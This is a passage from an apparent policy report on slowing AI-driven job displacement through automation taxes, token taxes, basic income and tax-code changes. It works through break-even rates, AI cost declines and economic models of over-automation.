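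As a partial substitute, ecologists can check whether a system is recovering more slowly from small disturbances, which often happens near a tipping point and can be detected without crossing it. Researchers studying human influence might check whether union membership or labour's share of income takes longer to recover after each recession. But Abrams and colleagues report that such signals have performed poorly on real data, and that they don't appear when the cause is a shock or a change too fast for the system to follow. Rapid progress in AI could well be such a change.

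There seems to be no measured estimate of the point at which a small change would reverse a trend in human influence. Some authors assert that such a point exists. Krook (2025), for example, whom Jedlička criticises, expects a slow decline in human autonomy that ends at a tipping point where people lose control of society. Others have built models, mostly of human skill and knowledge. *Human–AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse* (Wu, Kang and colleagues, 2026) simulates people who rely on language models that developers retrain on what those people produce. When people rely on the models enough, the simulation shifts into a state with less diverse knowledge.

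*The enrichment paradox* (2026) comes closest to giving a number at which a trend reverses. Its simulation raises AI capability in steps from 0.50 to 0.99 on an abstract scale, and human capability collapses at about 0.85. The collapse appears under every combination of settings tested, but at different levels of AI capability. When the same model replaces varied individuals with average behaviour, the change comes only at 1, because only random fluctuations push people into dependence earlier. The 0.85 figure therefore applies only to this simulation, and nothing links it to the capability of any existing AI system.

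*Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* (2026) presents a model with the same structure as the h and θ example, with a stable low state, a stable high state and an unstable threshold between them. In that model, a person who relies on AI can finish tasks faster while their underlying skill grows more slowly or shrinks. A government that relied on productivity figures would then get no warning as the threshold approached, because current output would still look healthy.

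## Taxing AI work when its cost advantage is small and when it is large

In Britain, coal and gas were close enough in cost that a carbon tax of £18 a tonne affected the choice between them. A firm choosing between a person and AI may face a much wider gap, with AI costing a tenth or a hundredth as much.

### The break-even rate

Let w be what a firm pays a person to do one task, and let c be what the same task costs with AI, including the model's fees, connecting it to the firm's systems and the time someone spends checking the result. A tax at rate t raises the AI cost to c(1 + t). The firm keeps the person if that exceeds w, so the break-even tax rate, at which the two cost the same, is w/c − 1. For a task that costs $40 with a person, the formula gives these results.

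| AI cost c | Firm's saving before tax | Break-even tax rate | Share of the saving that a 10% tax takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| $36 | $4 | 11% | 90% |
| $4 | $36 | 900% | 1.1% |
| $0.40 | $39.60 | 9,900% | 0.1% |

Between the last two rows, the firm's saving grows by only a tenth, but the break-even tax rate grows eleven-fold, because the tax is a percentage of the AI's cost, which has fallen almost to zero.

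The last column bears on how much such a tax could weaken the loop between AI profit and political influence. When the AI costs $36, a 10% tax takes most of the firm's profit from replacing the person, but when it costs $4, the firm keeps almost 99% of that profit. So unless the rate is very high, a tax that fails to keep a person doing the task also does little to weaken the loop.

The break-even rate also depends on which costs the government taxes. Suppose $30 of the $36 goes on integration and checking, and $6 on the model's fees. A tax on the fees alone has to add $4 to a $6 bill, so the break-even rate is 67% instead of 11%.

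### How many tasks are near break-even

A tax saves a task only if AI is cheaper than the person before the tax and more expensive after it, so the ratio c/w must lie between 1/(1 + t) and 1. A 10% tax saves tasks on which AI costs between 91% and 100% of what the person costs, and a 100% tax saves those between 50% and 100%. Even a 900% tax saves no task on which AI costs less than a tenth as much as the person.

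How much work this protects depends on how much cheaper AI is on each task. Suppose AI is cheaper than humans on 1,000 tasks. If AI's cost as a share of the human cost is spread evenly between 0% and 100%, a 10% tax protects about 91 of those tasks and a 100% tax protects 500. If it is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 1% to 100%, with as many tasks between 1% and 10% as between 10% and 100%, a 10% tax protects about 21 tasks and a 100% tax about 150.

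Nobody seems to have measured how AI's cost advantage varies across tasks. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026) come closest in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*. They estimated the costs and savings of automating 420 tasks that involve looking at things, such as inspecting goods, across 263 American occupations. If each firm builds its own system, the tasks worth automating account for about 11% of the pay for all these tasks. The share rises sharply if firms share a system and divide its development cost. So a good deal of work is currently safe from automation only because fixed costs are high. But we can't tell from the estimate how much of the 11% is only just worth automating, so that a modest tax would make it unprofitable to automate.

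Li and colleagues also point out that automation need not be all-or-nothing. Accuracy gets steeply more expensive as it approaches perfection, so firms often automate part of a task and stop when more accuracy is no longer worth the cost. Even a small tax would therefore reduce automation in every partly automated task, though perhaps only slightly. If each further percentage point of accuracy costs twice as much as the one before and is worth the same to the firm, a 10% tax makes the firm stop only about 0.14 percentage points earlier.

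For other tasks, the available figures suggest that AI is much cheaper than a person. In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025), human workers charged an average of $24.79 per task. A 10% tax would keep such a task with a person only if AI cost more than $22.54 before tax. *WorkBench Revisited* (2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 completed 97.7% of 690 office tasks at $0.355 each. In *Artificial Effort* (2026), the most accurate models did tasks from economics experiments for less than $0.25, a fraction of what an online participant would earn. These are different sets of tasks, and the AI figures leave out integration and checking, so comparing them directly would exaggerate the gap. But the model's fees alone would rarely bring the total close to the cost of a person.

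A firm can also respond to the tax by switching to a cheaper model before it considers rehiring anyone. On *Claw-Eval* (2026), a test of AI agents, GPT 5.4 cost $2.69 for each task it solved in all three attempts, and GLM 5 Turbo, which was almost as reliable, cost $0.58. A 100% tax would raise these costs to $5.38 and $1.16, so a firm that switched from GPT 5.4 to GLM 5 Turbo would pay less per task than it did before the tax.

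Economists can also study the question indirectly, by looking at how buyers respond to price. *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* (2026) collects estimates for cloud computing, where a 1% higher price is associated with roughly 0.5% to 1.2% less use. That is a considerable response, but buyers who rent less computing power may only be cutting waste. By contrast, the *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) finds that businesses use Anthropic's models more for the more expensive tasks. Coding costs over 50% more per task than sales work, yet it dominates use. Expensive tasks are probably also more valuable, so this doesn't prove that price is irrelevant, but it does suggest that for many buyers the fee is small compared with what they gain.

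### The delay a tax buys

A task that a tax saves today may not stay saved, because AI gets cheaper. If its cost falls f-fold each year, then after T years it has fallen by a factor of f to the power T. The tax multiplied the cost by 1 + t, and AI wins again once the price has fallen by that factor. The delay in years is therefore

ln(1 + t) / ln(f)

where ln is the natural logarithm. A 100% tax buys about 5 months if the cost falls five-fold a year and 3.6 months if it falls ten-fold. The wage does not appear in the formula, so the tax postpones the automation of a $40 task and a $4,000 task by the same period. To buy a delay of D years, the rate has to be f to the power D, minus 1. One year costs a 400% tax at the slower of these two rates and 900% at the faster.

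A permanent tax of this kind delays every stage of automation by a few months without changing its speed. This is very close to what Meadows expected from changing parameters.

The formula also assumes that price is the last obstacle to automation, when often it is AI's ability to do the task. If AI cannot do a task until a new model comes out, and that model does it for $4, the cost ratio starts at 10%, which is already too low for a 100% tax to cause any delay.

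Checking complicates the formula in the other direction, because human time does not get cheaper as models do. If checking the model's work costs $30 on a task a person would do for $40, a tax of more than 33% on the whole cost would keep the task with a person for as long as checking remained necessary. But the government would then be taxing the checker's wages to protect those of the person who does the task. A tax on only the model's fees avoids this, and the delay it causes follows the formula.

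### How fast AI gets cheaper

Estimates of f run from 1.7 to 13, so a 100% tax might buy anything from about 3 months to 16.

| Source | Fall in AI cost per year | Delay from a 10% tax | Delay from a 100% tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu | 1.7-fold | 68 days | 16 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues, low end | 5-fold | 22 days | 5.2 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues, high end | 10-fold | 15 days | 3.6 months |
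| Roodman and Bye | 13-fold | 14 days | 3.2 months |

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, estimated the cost of reaching a given score on tests of science, mathematics and software engineering from April 2024 to November 2025. They multiplied the number of tokens (short chunks of text that models read and write) each model used by the lowest price on offer. For the models that gave the best value, the cost of a given score fell five- to ten-fold a year. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, used a similar approach on five benchmarks and found that the cost fell 13-fold a year. It fell at a rate of 75-fold a year just after a model first reached a score, and 4.7-fold a year two years later.

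*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) builds something closer to an official price index, using 21,024 prices posted between February 2024 and August 2026. The index compares models of equal capability across the whole market instead of following the cheapest. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the price per token fell by about 40% a year, or 1.7-fold. The delay from a 100% tax is highly uncertain, with central estimates from about 9 months to 2 years, depending on how the index handles measurement error and benchmarks that may have leaked into training data.

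The two approaches conflict less than the table suggests. On a test of graduate-level science, Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of achieving the highest scores fell 31-fold a year, while the cost of achieving the lowest fell 1.7-fold, which matches Zhu's figure for the whole market. They also count the tokens a model needs, while Zhu measures the price per token and could not establish whether the cost per completed task fell. The periods differ too. Zhu found that the entire decline happened in 2025, half of it in two months when new models arrived, and that prices did not fall between January and July 2026.

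A firm deciding whether to use AI for a task will look at the cheapest model that can do it, so the estimates that show prices falling faster seem the better guide for tasks AI has only just become able to do. The estimates that show slower declines fit simple work that AI has been able to do for years. A tax would delay automation longest for that simple work, but AI probably already undercuts people there by more than any ordinary tax rate could offset.

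Two findings weaken the case for assuming that AI costs fall steeply everywhere. The price of an existing model falls by only about 7% a year in Zhu's data, so for a firm that never changed models, falling prices would take roughly ten years to cancel out a 100% tax, though its competitors would probably switch models sooner. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the most advanced models rises 3- to 18-fold a year, because they are larger and reason at greater length. Work that only those models can do may therefore start out expensive enough for a tax to matter. Roodman and Bye themselves call benchmarks an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market.

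### A percentage or a fixed charge

Unlike a fixed charge, a percentage tax shrinks with the price it applies to. The same $40 task can illustrate the difference between a 10% tax and a charge of $1 per task.

| AI cost c | 10% tax | $1 charge as a share of AI cost | Fixed charge needed to keep the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| $36 | $3.60 | 3% | $4 |
| $4 | $0.40 | 25% | $36 |
| $0.40 | $0.04 | 250% | $39.60 |

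The break-even percentage has no upper limit, but the break-even charge, w − c, never exceeds the person's own cost. A charge of $40 would protect this task however cheap AI became. It would also protect cheaper tasks, such as a customer query that costs $2 to answer by hand, but not a $4,000 legal opinion that AI can write for $50. A flat charge per task therefore favours people who do many small jobs over those who do a few large ones.

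Tax officials can count tokens, which providers already bill for, more easily than tasks, because a firm could describe a day's work as one task or as fifty. A token tax can be a fixed amount per token or a percentage of the price, and the difference between the two grows as prices fall. The price of running a model at the level of GPT-3.5 fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price*. A fixed tax of $1 per million tokens would have added 5% to the bill at the start of that period and more than 1,400% at the end.

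But a token is a poor unit of work. Different models split the same sentence into different numbers of tokens, and the number also varies by language. On *Claw-Eval*, DeepSeek V3.2 used 237,000 tokens and cost $0.07 per attempt, while Claude Opus 4.6 used 114,000 and cost $0.63. A charge of $1 per million tokens would add 339% to the DeepSeek bill and 18% to the Claude bill. The National Law Review makes the general objection that the burden would depend on which model a business uses and very little on the value of the work.

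The law would also have to specify which tokens count. An AI agent that writes software rereads the same files many times, and providers charge much less for this cached input than for new text. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) reports that for one model, Kimi K3, at low reasoning effort, cached input made up 90% of tokens but 27% of the cost, and output made up 3.6% of tokens but 54% of the cost. If a government taxed every token at the same rate, most of the tax on this agent would fall on cached input. If it taxed only output, the rate would have to be almost 28 times as high to raise the same amount.

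*Position* avoids some of these problems by proposing a percentage of the provider's bill. A 10% tax on tokens that cost $1 would be $0.10. *Position* also argues that a token tax tracks the value of displaced work better than a tax on computation would. If a developer halves the computation needed to write the same 1,000 tokens, a tax on computation halves while a token tax stays constant. This is true of a fixed charge per token, but revenue from the percentage tax that *Position* proposes would also halve if the developer passed on the saving in its price.

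*Position* proposes taxing only final consumption and exempting AI that one business sells to another, to avoid distorting production. Under that rule, an insurer that replaced its claims handlers with AI would presumably pay no tax, so its comparison of w and c would not change. The tax could still raise revenue from consumers, but it would not make the insurer more likely to keep its staff.

### Costs that slow automation without a tax

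Model fees may be the smallest part of what automation costs. Suppose a firm pays Claude Fable 5's $0.355 per task, and an employee on $40 an hour spends three minutes checking each result. Suppose also that about one task in forty goes wrong, the failure rate in *WorkBench Revisited*, and that each failure takes an hour to fix. The firm then spends an average of $2 on checking and $0.92 on repairs per task, for a total of about $3.28. A 10% tax on the fee would add less than 4 cents, or about 1%, while halving the checking time would save $1.

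Fixed costs can outweigh even these. A firm might spend $100,000 setting up a system that then costs $2 per task to run. If the firm has 3,000 tasks for it, the AI costs $35.33 per task and the break-even tax rate is 13%. If it has 100,000, the AI costs $3 per task and the break-even rate is 1,233%. The same modest tax might therefore keep people at work in a small firm and make no difference in a large one. It would stop protecting the small firm's workers too once a vendor sold the system as a service and spread the setup cost over many customers.

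Some AI work is not yet good enough at any price. The research institute Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own work and reported in November 2026 that none, including the two that lead its capabilities index, met the standard it expects of an employee. Where quality is the obstacle, an employer would keep the person even without a tax. But a small tax can change the employer's choice when checking and setup keep the cost of AI close to that of a person. Better models are likely to need less checking, so small taxes would change fewer of these choices as models improve.

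### What a delay is worth

A firm that keeps a person because of the tax spends an extra w − c, the wage minus the cost of AI. At a wage of $40, this waste is $4 per task when AI costs $36, which may be a fair price for a few more months of employment. When AI costs $4, the waste is $36, and the government could instead let the firm automate, tax its gain and pay the worker most of that $36 without requiring any work. If income were all that mattered, delaying automation would be a poor use of money whenever AI was much cheaper than the worker.

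The better argument for delay is that workers have leverage while employers still need them, and a payment of the same size would not restore it. According to *Position*, governments should pass such taxes early, before they lose the incentive to look after citizens whose work they no longer need. On this view, the extra months are valuable if people can use them to secure lasting protections while they still have some power.

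A few months is not much time for that. Five months is about a tenth of a four-year parliamentary term. In the model with the threshold θ, a government had 2.8 units of time to undo its mistake. If a unit were a year, postponing the decline by five months would extend the deadline to about 3.2 years.

Even this five-month delay may not help, depending on what prompts governments to act. If a bill is already before parliament or an election is due, more people will still have their jobs when politicians decide. But if politicians act only after large and visible job losses, the tax delays both the losses and the response by five months, and people are no better placed when the response comes.

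## Which policy numbers change firms' incentive to automate

A firm that compares only the wage with the cost of AI ignores the fact that the people it replaces are also customers. When a supermarket chain automates its checkouts, the former cashiers buy less from that chain and from its competitors. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models this side effect and compares six policies. In the model, only a tax on each automated task fully corrects the problem. A basic income and a tax on profits don't affect the decision to automate, however large they are.

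### Why competing firms automate too much

In the model, N identical firms share a market equally. As before, a task costs w when a person does it and c when AI does it, so automating it saves s = w − c. Firms automate the easiest tasks first, and each further task costs more to integrate into their systems. The friction k is the cost of integrating the last and hardest task.

Automation also reduces sales. Displaced workers recover a share η (eta) of their lost wages through new jobs or transfers, and workers spend a share λ (lambda) of their income on the industry's products. Each replacement therefore costs the industry

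ℓ = λ(1 − η)w

in sales. The firm that replaced the worker loses only ℓ/N of this, and its competitors lose the rest.

A firm stops automating when the next task would cost more to integrate than it saves, after subtracting the firm's own share of the lost sales from the saving. By then it has automated a fraction (s − ℓ/N)/k of its tasks. If the firms decided together to maximise joint profit, they would count the whole loss and stop at (s − ℓ)/k. Neither fraction can go below 0 or above 1.

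The paper illustrates this with invented values, measured against a wage of 1. AI costs 0.30 per task, which saves the firm 0.70. Workers spend half their income in the industry and recover 30% of lost wages, so each automated task reduces demand by 0.35. With seven firms, each firm takes only 0.05 of that loss into account. If k is 1, each firm automates 65% of its tasks, but their joint profit would be highest if each automated 35%. For the $40 task from the last section, the AI would cost $12 and the industry would lose $14 in sales, but the firm would take only $2 of that loss into account.

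Firms and workers both lose from the extra automation. Compared with no automation, each firm gains 0.061 per task at 35% automation but only 0.016 at 65%. Workers keep about 76% of their original income at 35% and about 55% at 65%.

A firm that sees the problem still has no incentive to automate less. If one of the seven cut back to 35% alone, it would lose 0.045 per task, while its six competitors would gain 0.09 between them. This is true whatever the others do, so an agreement to automate less would hold only if someone could enforce it. More competition worsens the problem. A monopolist, which bears the whole loss, would automate 35% of its tasks, two firms would each automate 52.5%, and a very large number of firms would each approach 70%.

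The remedy is to charge each firm for the sales it takes from the others, ℓ(1 − 1/N), which here is 0.30 per automated task. This is a Pigouvian tax, a charge for harm done to others. The tax reduces the firm's saving from 0.70 to 0.40, so the firm now automates 35% of its tasks.

The corrective tax of 0.30 equals the price of the AI, so its rate is 100%. A 10% tax would add only 0.03 and reduce automation from 65% to 62%. The corrective tax stays at 0.30 as AI gets cheaper, because it depends on lost wages and not on the price of AI. A percentage tax would shrink as that price fell, so a corrective tax would work better if it were tied to wages.

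The size of the tax depends heavily on λ, the share of workers' income spent in the industry. A value of one half might fit all mass-market goods combined, but it is high for a single industry. For an industry that receives 5% of workers' income, the formula gives a tax of 0.03, which would lower automation from 69.5% to 66.5%. This smaller tax does not account for sales lost in other industries, so a finance ministry that applied the formula one industry at a time would set all its rates too low.

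### Tax rates that change nothing

Setting k to 1 means the hardest task costs as much to integrate as the worker's whole wage. AI that is easier to install would have a lower k. If k is 0.5, the formula gives 130%, so firms automate everything and still gain 0.15 on the last task. A tax below 0.15 then raises revenue without saving any jobs. A tax of 0.30 reduces automation to 70%, which is also the level that maximizes joint profit.

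The same formulas show what happens as the friction falls further.

| Friction k | Automated without a tax | Tax below which nothing changes | Automated with a tax of 0.30 | Best for joint profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | None | 35% | 35% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 0.15 | 70% | 70% |
| 0.2 | 100% | 0.45 | 100% | 100% |
| 0 | 100% | 0.65 | 100% | 100% |

A tax of 0.65 stops all automation in every row, but the range of lower taxes that have any effect depends on the friction. At a friction of 0.2, a tax below 0.45 has no effect, and each extra 0.01 between 0.45 and 0.65 returns 5% of all tasks to people. With no friction, firms automate every task if the tax is just below 0.65 and none if it is just above.

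At 0.65 the cheaper option changes, as it did with British coal. The tax resembles Meadows' exception, a number that has no effect over most of its range and then a large one, but no reinforcing loop takes over here. The jump is sharper than it would be in a real economy because the model's firms are all alike. Supermarket chains with different wages and computer systems would respond at different tax rates, so even a low tax would probably affect a few of them.

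At a friction of 0.2, full automation gives the highest joint profit, so firms no longer automate more than is good for them collectively. The efficiency argument for an automation tax therefore disappears just when displacement is complete. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas write that the remaining problem is that the lost wages do not come back. For this "post-labor" case, they recommend a basic income funded by a tax on profits.

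Efficiency here counts only joint profit, which leaves out workers. In the example, automating the last task adds 0.15 to joint profit and takes 0.70 from workers' income. The paper argues that even a planner who cared about workers would choose full automation in the post-labor case. This assumes that the saving per task can grow without limit, but in the basic model it cannot exceed the wage. With the values used here, a planner who put more than about 18% of the weight on workers' income and the rest on profits would choose less than full automation.

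### Levels and incentives

A basic income gives everyone the same payment, employed or not. Suppose it raises each supermarket chain's sales by 10 million dollars. A chain receives the 10 million whether or not it replaces another cashier, so the payment does not affect that choice, and neither would a payment twice as large. In the paper's terms, a basic income changes the level of profit but not the difference in profit between automating a task and not automating it.

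A profit tax fails to discourage automation for a similar reason. If replacing a cashier would raise the chain's profit by 100 dollars, a 30% tax leaves it 70 dollars better off, so it still has a reason to automate. This assumes the firm can deduct the full cost of the AI and its integration. If tax law allows smaller deductions, a profit tax would discourage some automation, while deductions worth more than the full cost would encourage it.

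Retraining and worker equity change firms' decisions about automation, though not always in the expected direction. The table gives the paper's conclusions on all six instruments, and its last column applies the paper's formulas to the example with seven firms and a friction of 1. The second column covers cases where replacing a worker costs the industry more in sales than it saves in wages. In these cases, when there are only a few firms, they have no reason to automate, and some instruments change how many competitors it takes before automation begins.

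| Instrument | Changes the number of firms at which automation begins? | Changes the gap between actual and best rate? | Corrects the problem? | Actual and best rate in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Yes | Yes | Partially | 67% and 50% if workers recover 60% of wages |
| Basic income | No | No | No | 65% and 35% at any level |
| Profit tax | No | No | No | 65% and 35% at any rate below 100% |
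| Worker equity | Yes | Yes | Partially | 64.5% and 35% if workers receive 20% of profits |
| Private bargaining | No | Partially | No | 50% for four firms that agree, 65% for the other three, and 35% |
| Automation tax | Yes | Yes | Yes | 35% and 35% at 0.30 per task |

Retraining closes part of the gap by raising the best rate of automation. When displaced workers find good jobs, automation destroys less demand, so firms have less reason to hold back, and they automate slightly more. That is good for anyone worried about lost income. But a country that wants to keep people in the roles that give them influence should not expect retraining to slow their replacement, because retraining only moves them into other roles.

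Worker equity reduces firms' incentive to automate, but only very slightly. A firm that shares its profits with its staff recovers only a few cents of each dollar in sales, because they spend most of the money at competitors, so no firm would do it voluntarily. Even if every firm gave its workers all its profits, the automated share would fall only to 61%.

The economist Ronald Coase suggested that people can sometimes settle such harms by bargaining among themselves. Private bargaining fails here because every firm does better outside the agreement than in it, and no firm can check how much the others automate. A merger of all seven firms would work as a remedy for lost demand, since a monopolist automates only 35%. But it would also give one company the whole industry's profits and the political influence they buy, which could easily make gradual disempowerment worse.

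### Does the basic income result depend on its definition?

The basic-income campaigner Scott Santens, in *Economists Just Proved UBI Can't Stop AI Layoffs*, accepts that the trap exists but thinks the model's verdict on basic income follows from treating the payment as a constant, which cannot change anyone's behaviour. He argues that a real basic income would let people retrain, wait for a better job or start a business. All of these would raise η, the share of lost wages that displaced workers recover, and a higher η narrows the gap in the paper's own model.

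Santens is right about the definition, and the paper says its result does not cover every design of basic income. It is unclear whether the payment would raise η, the share of their former pay that displaced workers recover. Someone who can afford to wait may find a better job but also goes longer without a wage. Santens cites research on Alaska, which has paid residents a dividend since 1982, that found no effect on total employment and slightly more part-time work. Those results are evidence against the fear that people would stop working, but they do not measure η.

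Even if he is right about η, a basic income would act like retraining in the table, making automation less harmful without slowing it. That would suit him, since he wants machines to take over work as fast as they safely can and would tax automation to pay for the dividend. The paper also supports his claim that the two policies do not compete. It describes them as complements, because the tax changes firms' decisions to automate and the payment supports household spending.

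A basic income may even increase automation slightly. It raises every firm's sales, which attracts new firms to the industry, and each firm then bears a smaller share of the demand it destroys by automating. In the example, an increase from seven firms to fourteen would raise the automated share from 65% to 67.5%.

Santens also objects that the model treats human and AI products as identical. He expects people with a secure income to pay extra for live music or handmade goods. If enough of them did, replacing a person would also lower the price a firm could charge, so payments to households would affect its decision to automate after all. He gives no evidence of how large this effect might be.

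### Owners' spending, wages and better AI

The basic model assumes that owners spend none of their profits in the industry. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas defend this by arguing that rich people have already bought most of the ordinary goods they want, so extra income goes into luxuries and savings. They also find that relaxing the assumption makes little difference. If owners spent half their profits in the industry, firms in the example would still automate 61% of their tasks, because the money would be spread across all seven firms.

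People who lose their jobs look for others, which pushes wages down and makes AI less attractive to firms. If the wage falls from 1 to 0.8, firms automate 46% of tasks instead of 65%, a larger reduction than any plausible level of worker equity achieves. Workers' total income is still about 54% of what it was before automation, almost the same as when wages were fixed, with more people employed at lower pay. This might be better for workers' influence, because employers still need them, but it would be a poor way to protect living standards. To stop automation altogether, the wage would have to fall to about 0.32, barely above the cost of the AI.

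In the model, better AI makes over-automation worse, even if it makes the economy richer. If AI produces more per task than a person, each firm expects to take customers from its competitors by automating faster. All the firms do so, none gains market share, and a tax of 0.30 is no longer enough. However, the calculation measures money, not goods. Prices fall as output rises, so households with less money may still be able to buy more, and the paper acknowledges that its measure misses this.

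The model also leaves out foreign trade. If only one country introduced the tax, the automated work might move abroad, which is why the paper mentions international coordination or a charge on imports.

### What if interest rates make up the lost demand?

The most serious objection to the tax is macroeconomic. The income that workers lose goes to owners, who save more of it. The extra saving lowers interest rates, which encourages firms and households to borrow and spend. If rates fall far enough, total demand recovers, and the firms' collective loss and the case for the tax both disappear. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas accept this for an economy without frictions. They reply that rates may already be near zero, or that displaced workers may be unable to borrow against wages they hope to earn later. Their model includes neither interest rates nor borrowing, so they argue for this reply without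 modelling it.

Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, do model interest rates and find the same external effect. If the central bank does nothing, automation can cause a slump in which productivity rises while output and employment fall. If it cuts rates enough to maintain full employment, the economy booms instead, and workers eventually consume more even though their share of income is smaller.

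Early on, real wages have to fall to keep everyone employed. Employers seldom cut pay in money terms, so this happens through higher prices, and the central bank must choose between more inflation and more unemployment. Later, weak spending by workers may require an interest rate below zero, which the bank cannot set. Fornaro and Wolf therefore favour employment subsidies or lower taxes on labour, which reduce the cost of employing people and support their incomes. They do not claim that a slump is the likely outcome.

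Like an automation tax, an employment subsidy changes firms' incentive to automate. In the seven-firm example, paying firms 0.30 for each task a person still does would reduce the saving from automation by as much as a tax of 0.30 on each automated task. At 35% automation, however, the tax would raise about 0.11 per task, averaged over all tasks, while the subsidy would cost about 0.20. A government losing income tax as people lose their jobs would struggle to keep paying the subsidy.

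Fornaro and Wolf also assume that capital is always cheap enough for firms to automate everything the technology allows, so a small tax changes nothing in their model. They use the subsidy to support employment in the tasks that machines cannot yet do. Both papers agree that lost demand could be a problem, but only *The AI Layoff Trap* gives a reason to think that a tax would slow automation, and that reason depends on the assumption that some tasks remain hard to integrate.

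No data yet show that the trap exists. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest looking for falling profits alongside mass layoffs, because technology that cuts costs would normally raise profits. They expect the clearest signs in industries with many competing firms, such as customer support. They acknowledge that displacement has not yet reached the necessary scale.

### Lost demand is not lost influence

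The model measures lost demand and leaves out votes, lobbying and strikes, so it doesn't directly measure political influence. A tax of 0.30 maximises firms' joint profit, but there is no reason why the same rate should preserve people's influence. If workers' leverage falls faster than their spending, the tax would have to be higher. A tax might also be needed at a friction of 0.2, where there is no longer an economic argument for one.

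The tax's effect on the loop between AI profit and political influence depends on where the revenue goes. If the government returns it to the automating firms as equal payments, their gain from automation rises from 0.016 to 0.061 per task, which leaves them more money for lobbying than before the tax. If the government keeps the revenue, the firms end up worse off than if they had never automated. AI vendors lose in both cases. Assuming they receive the whole 0.30 that a task costs, their sales fall from about 0.20 to 0.11 per task, again counting all tasks.

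## Automation tax rates in research and in practice

In the seven-firm example, which used invented values, the corrective tax equalled the entire price of the AI. Economists who fit their models to real economies get much lower rates, from zero to about 13%, and in some of their models the best policy is to subsidise automation at first. American tax law already favours automation by taxing wages far more heavily than machines.

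### How the United States taxes people and machines

In *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020) estimated effective tax rates, which combine the taxes and deductions on a worker's pay or the income from a machine. The rate on labour was 25.5%, or 33.5% counting the benefits people lose when they find work. The rate on equipment and software fell from about 20% in 2000 to about 10% in the 2010s, and to about 5% after the 2017 tax reform. More generous depreciation rules account for about half of the fall up to the 2010s.

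Depreciation rules determine when a firm may deduct the price of a machine from its taxable profit. Suppose the machine costs $100,000 and the profit tax is 21%. The deduction saves the firm $21,000 under any timetable, but the saving is worth more the sooner it comes. If the firm has to spread the deduction evenly over ten years, the saving is worth only about $17,000 today at 5% interest.

The 2017 law let firms deduct the full price at once, then reduced that share each year from 2023, to 40% by 2025. Congress restored the full deduction permanently in 2025. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Marginal Effective Tax Rates* (2025), this cut the effective tax rate on companies' equipment from 10.8% to 3.3%, and on ready-made software from 20.2% to 1.8%. If a company buys software entirely with borrowed money, the rate is about −23%, a subsidy, because the company also deducts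 the interest. These estimates use a different method from those of Acemoglu and colleagues, so they don't extend that series, but they show the gap between tax rates on labor and on machines widening again.

The gap matters less for automation than it appears to, because the tax on machines applies only to the return left after wear and tear. Suppose equipment worth $100,000 loses 13.9% of its value each year and has to earn its investors 4.4% after tax, roughly the averages in the paper by Acemoglu and colleagues. It has to bring in about $18,800 a year at an effective tax rate of 10%, and about $18,500 at 5%. Halving the tax rate therefore lowers the cost of using the machine by only 1.4%. The Congressional Research Service likewise estimates that the 2025 changes lowered the cost of using business assets by 2.3%, enough to raise investment by about 1.4%.

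The tax on pay matters more. If the government abolished it and take-home pay stayed the same, a firm would pay $29.80 instead of $40 for a person to do the task from earlier sections. Firms would then keep people on tasks where AI costs at least three quarters as much as a person does now, but not on tasks where AI costs $4.

### Rates that offset the tax on pay

In the model Acemoglu and colleagues use, firms automate tasks until a machine and a person cost the same. A firm therefore saves almost nothing by automating the last of these tasks, yet someone loses work. If taxes on pay have already pushed employment too low, losing that job leaves society worse off, and a tax that prevents the loss does more good than harm.

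"Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?" argues that it would be better to lower the tax rate on labour to 18.22% and raise the rate on capital to 26.65%, which would make an automation tax unnecessary. If the government can't do that, the best automation tax is, by its estimate, between 10% and 13%, depending on which other taxes the government can change. With a 10.15% tax, firms automate a task only if doing so cuts its cost by more than 10.15%.

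| Policy | Automation tax | Employment | Labour's share of income | Net output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best taxes on labour and capital | None | +4.02% | +0.78 points | +0.44% |
| Automation tax alone | 10.15% | +1.14% | +1.93 points | −0.10% |
| Automation tax with a lower tax on capital | 12.9% | +1.59% | +2.44 points | +0.16% |
| Automation tax with a lower tax on labour | 13.07% | +1.96% | +2.54 points | +0.20% |

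Economists would choose the policy in the first row, which gives the largest gain in welfare. Someone worried about relative disempowerment might prefer a policy with an automation tax, because those policies raise labour's share of income at least twice as much. Even so, they raise it by at most 2.5 percentage points, from 56%.

Taxing automation is consistent with lowering the tax on capital because the automation tax applies only to machines in tasks that people do comparatively well. Cheaper machines in tasks that no person would do anyway make the economy more productive without putting anyone out of work.

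### Rates that narrow wage gaps

*Should Robots Be Taxed?* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2022) argues for taxing robots to help with redistribution. In its model, robots replace routine workers and make other workers more productive, so cheaper robots widen the pay gap between the two groups. The government wants to help routine workers but can observe only what people earn, not what they could earn.

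Suppose routine workers earn $20 an hour and other workers earn $60 (both wages are invented), and the government gives a generous benefit to anyone who earns $800 a week. A routine worker qualifies by working 40 hours, but a better-paid worker can qualify by working just over 13. If a robot tax moved the two wages to $21 and $58, the better-paid worker would need about 14.5 hours to match what a routine worker earns in 40. Cutting hours to collect the benefit would become a little less attractive, so the government could afford to make the benefit a little more generous.

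In the December 2020 version of the paper, the best tax on robots is 5.1% in the decade from 2018, 2.2% in the next, 0.6% in the one after and zero from then on. US law after 2017 already implied an effective rate of 1.8%. The tax falls over time because it is meant to help people who chose routine work in the past and cannot retrain. Once they retire, the government does better to give young people a reason to learn other skills. But the government would have to commit to this, since at every later date it would gain by taxing robots again to help the routine workers of the day.

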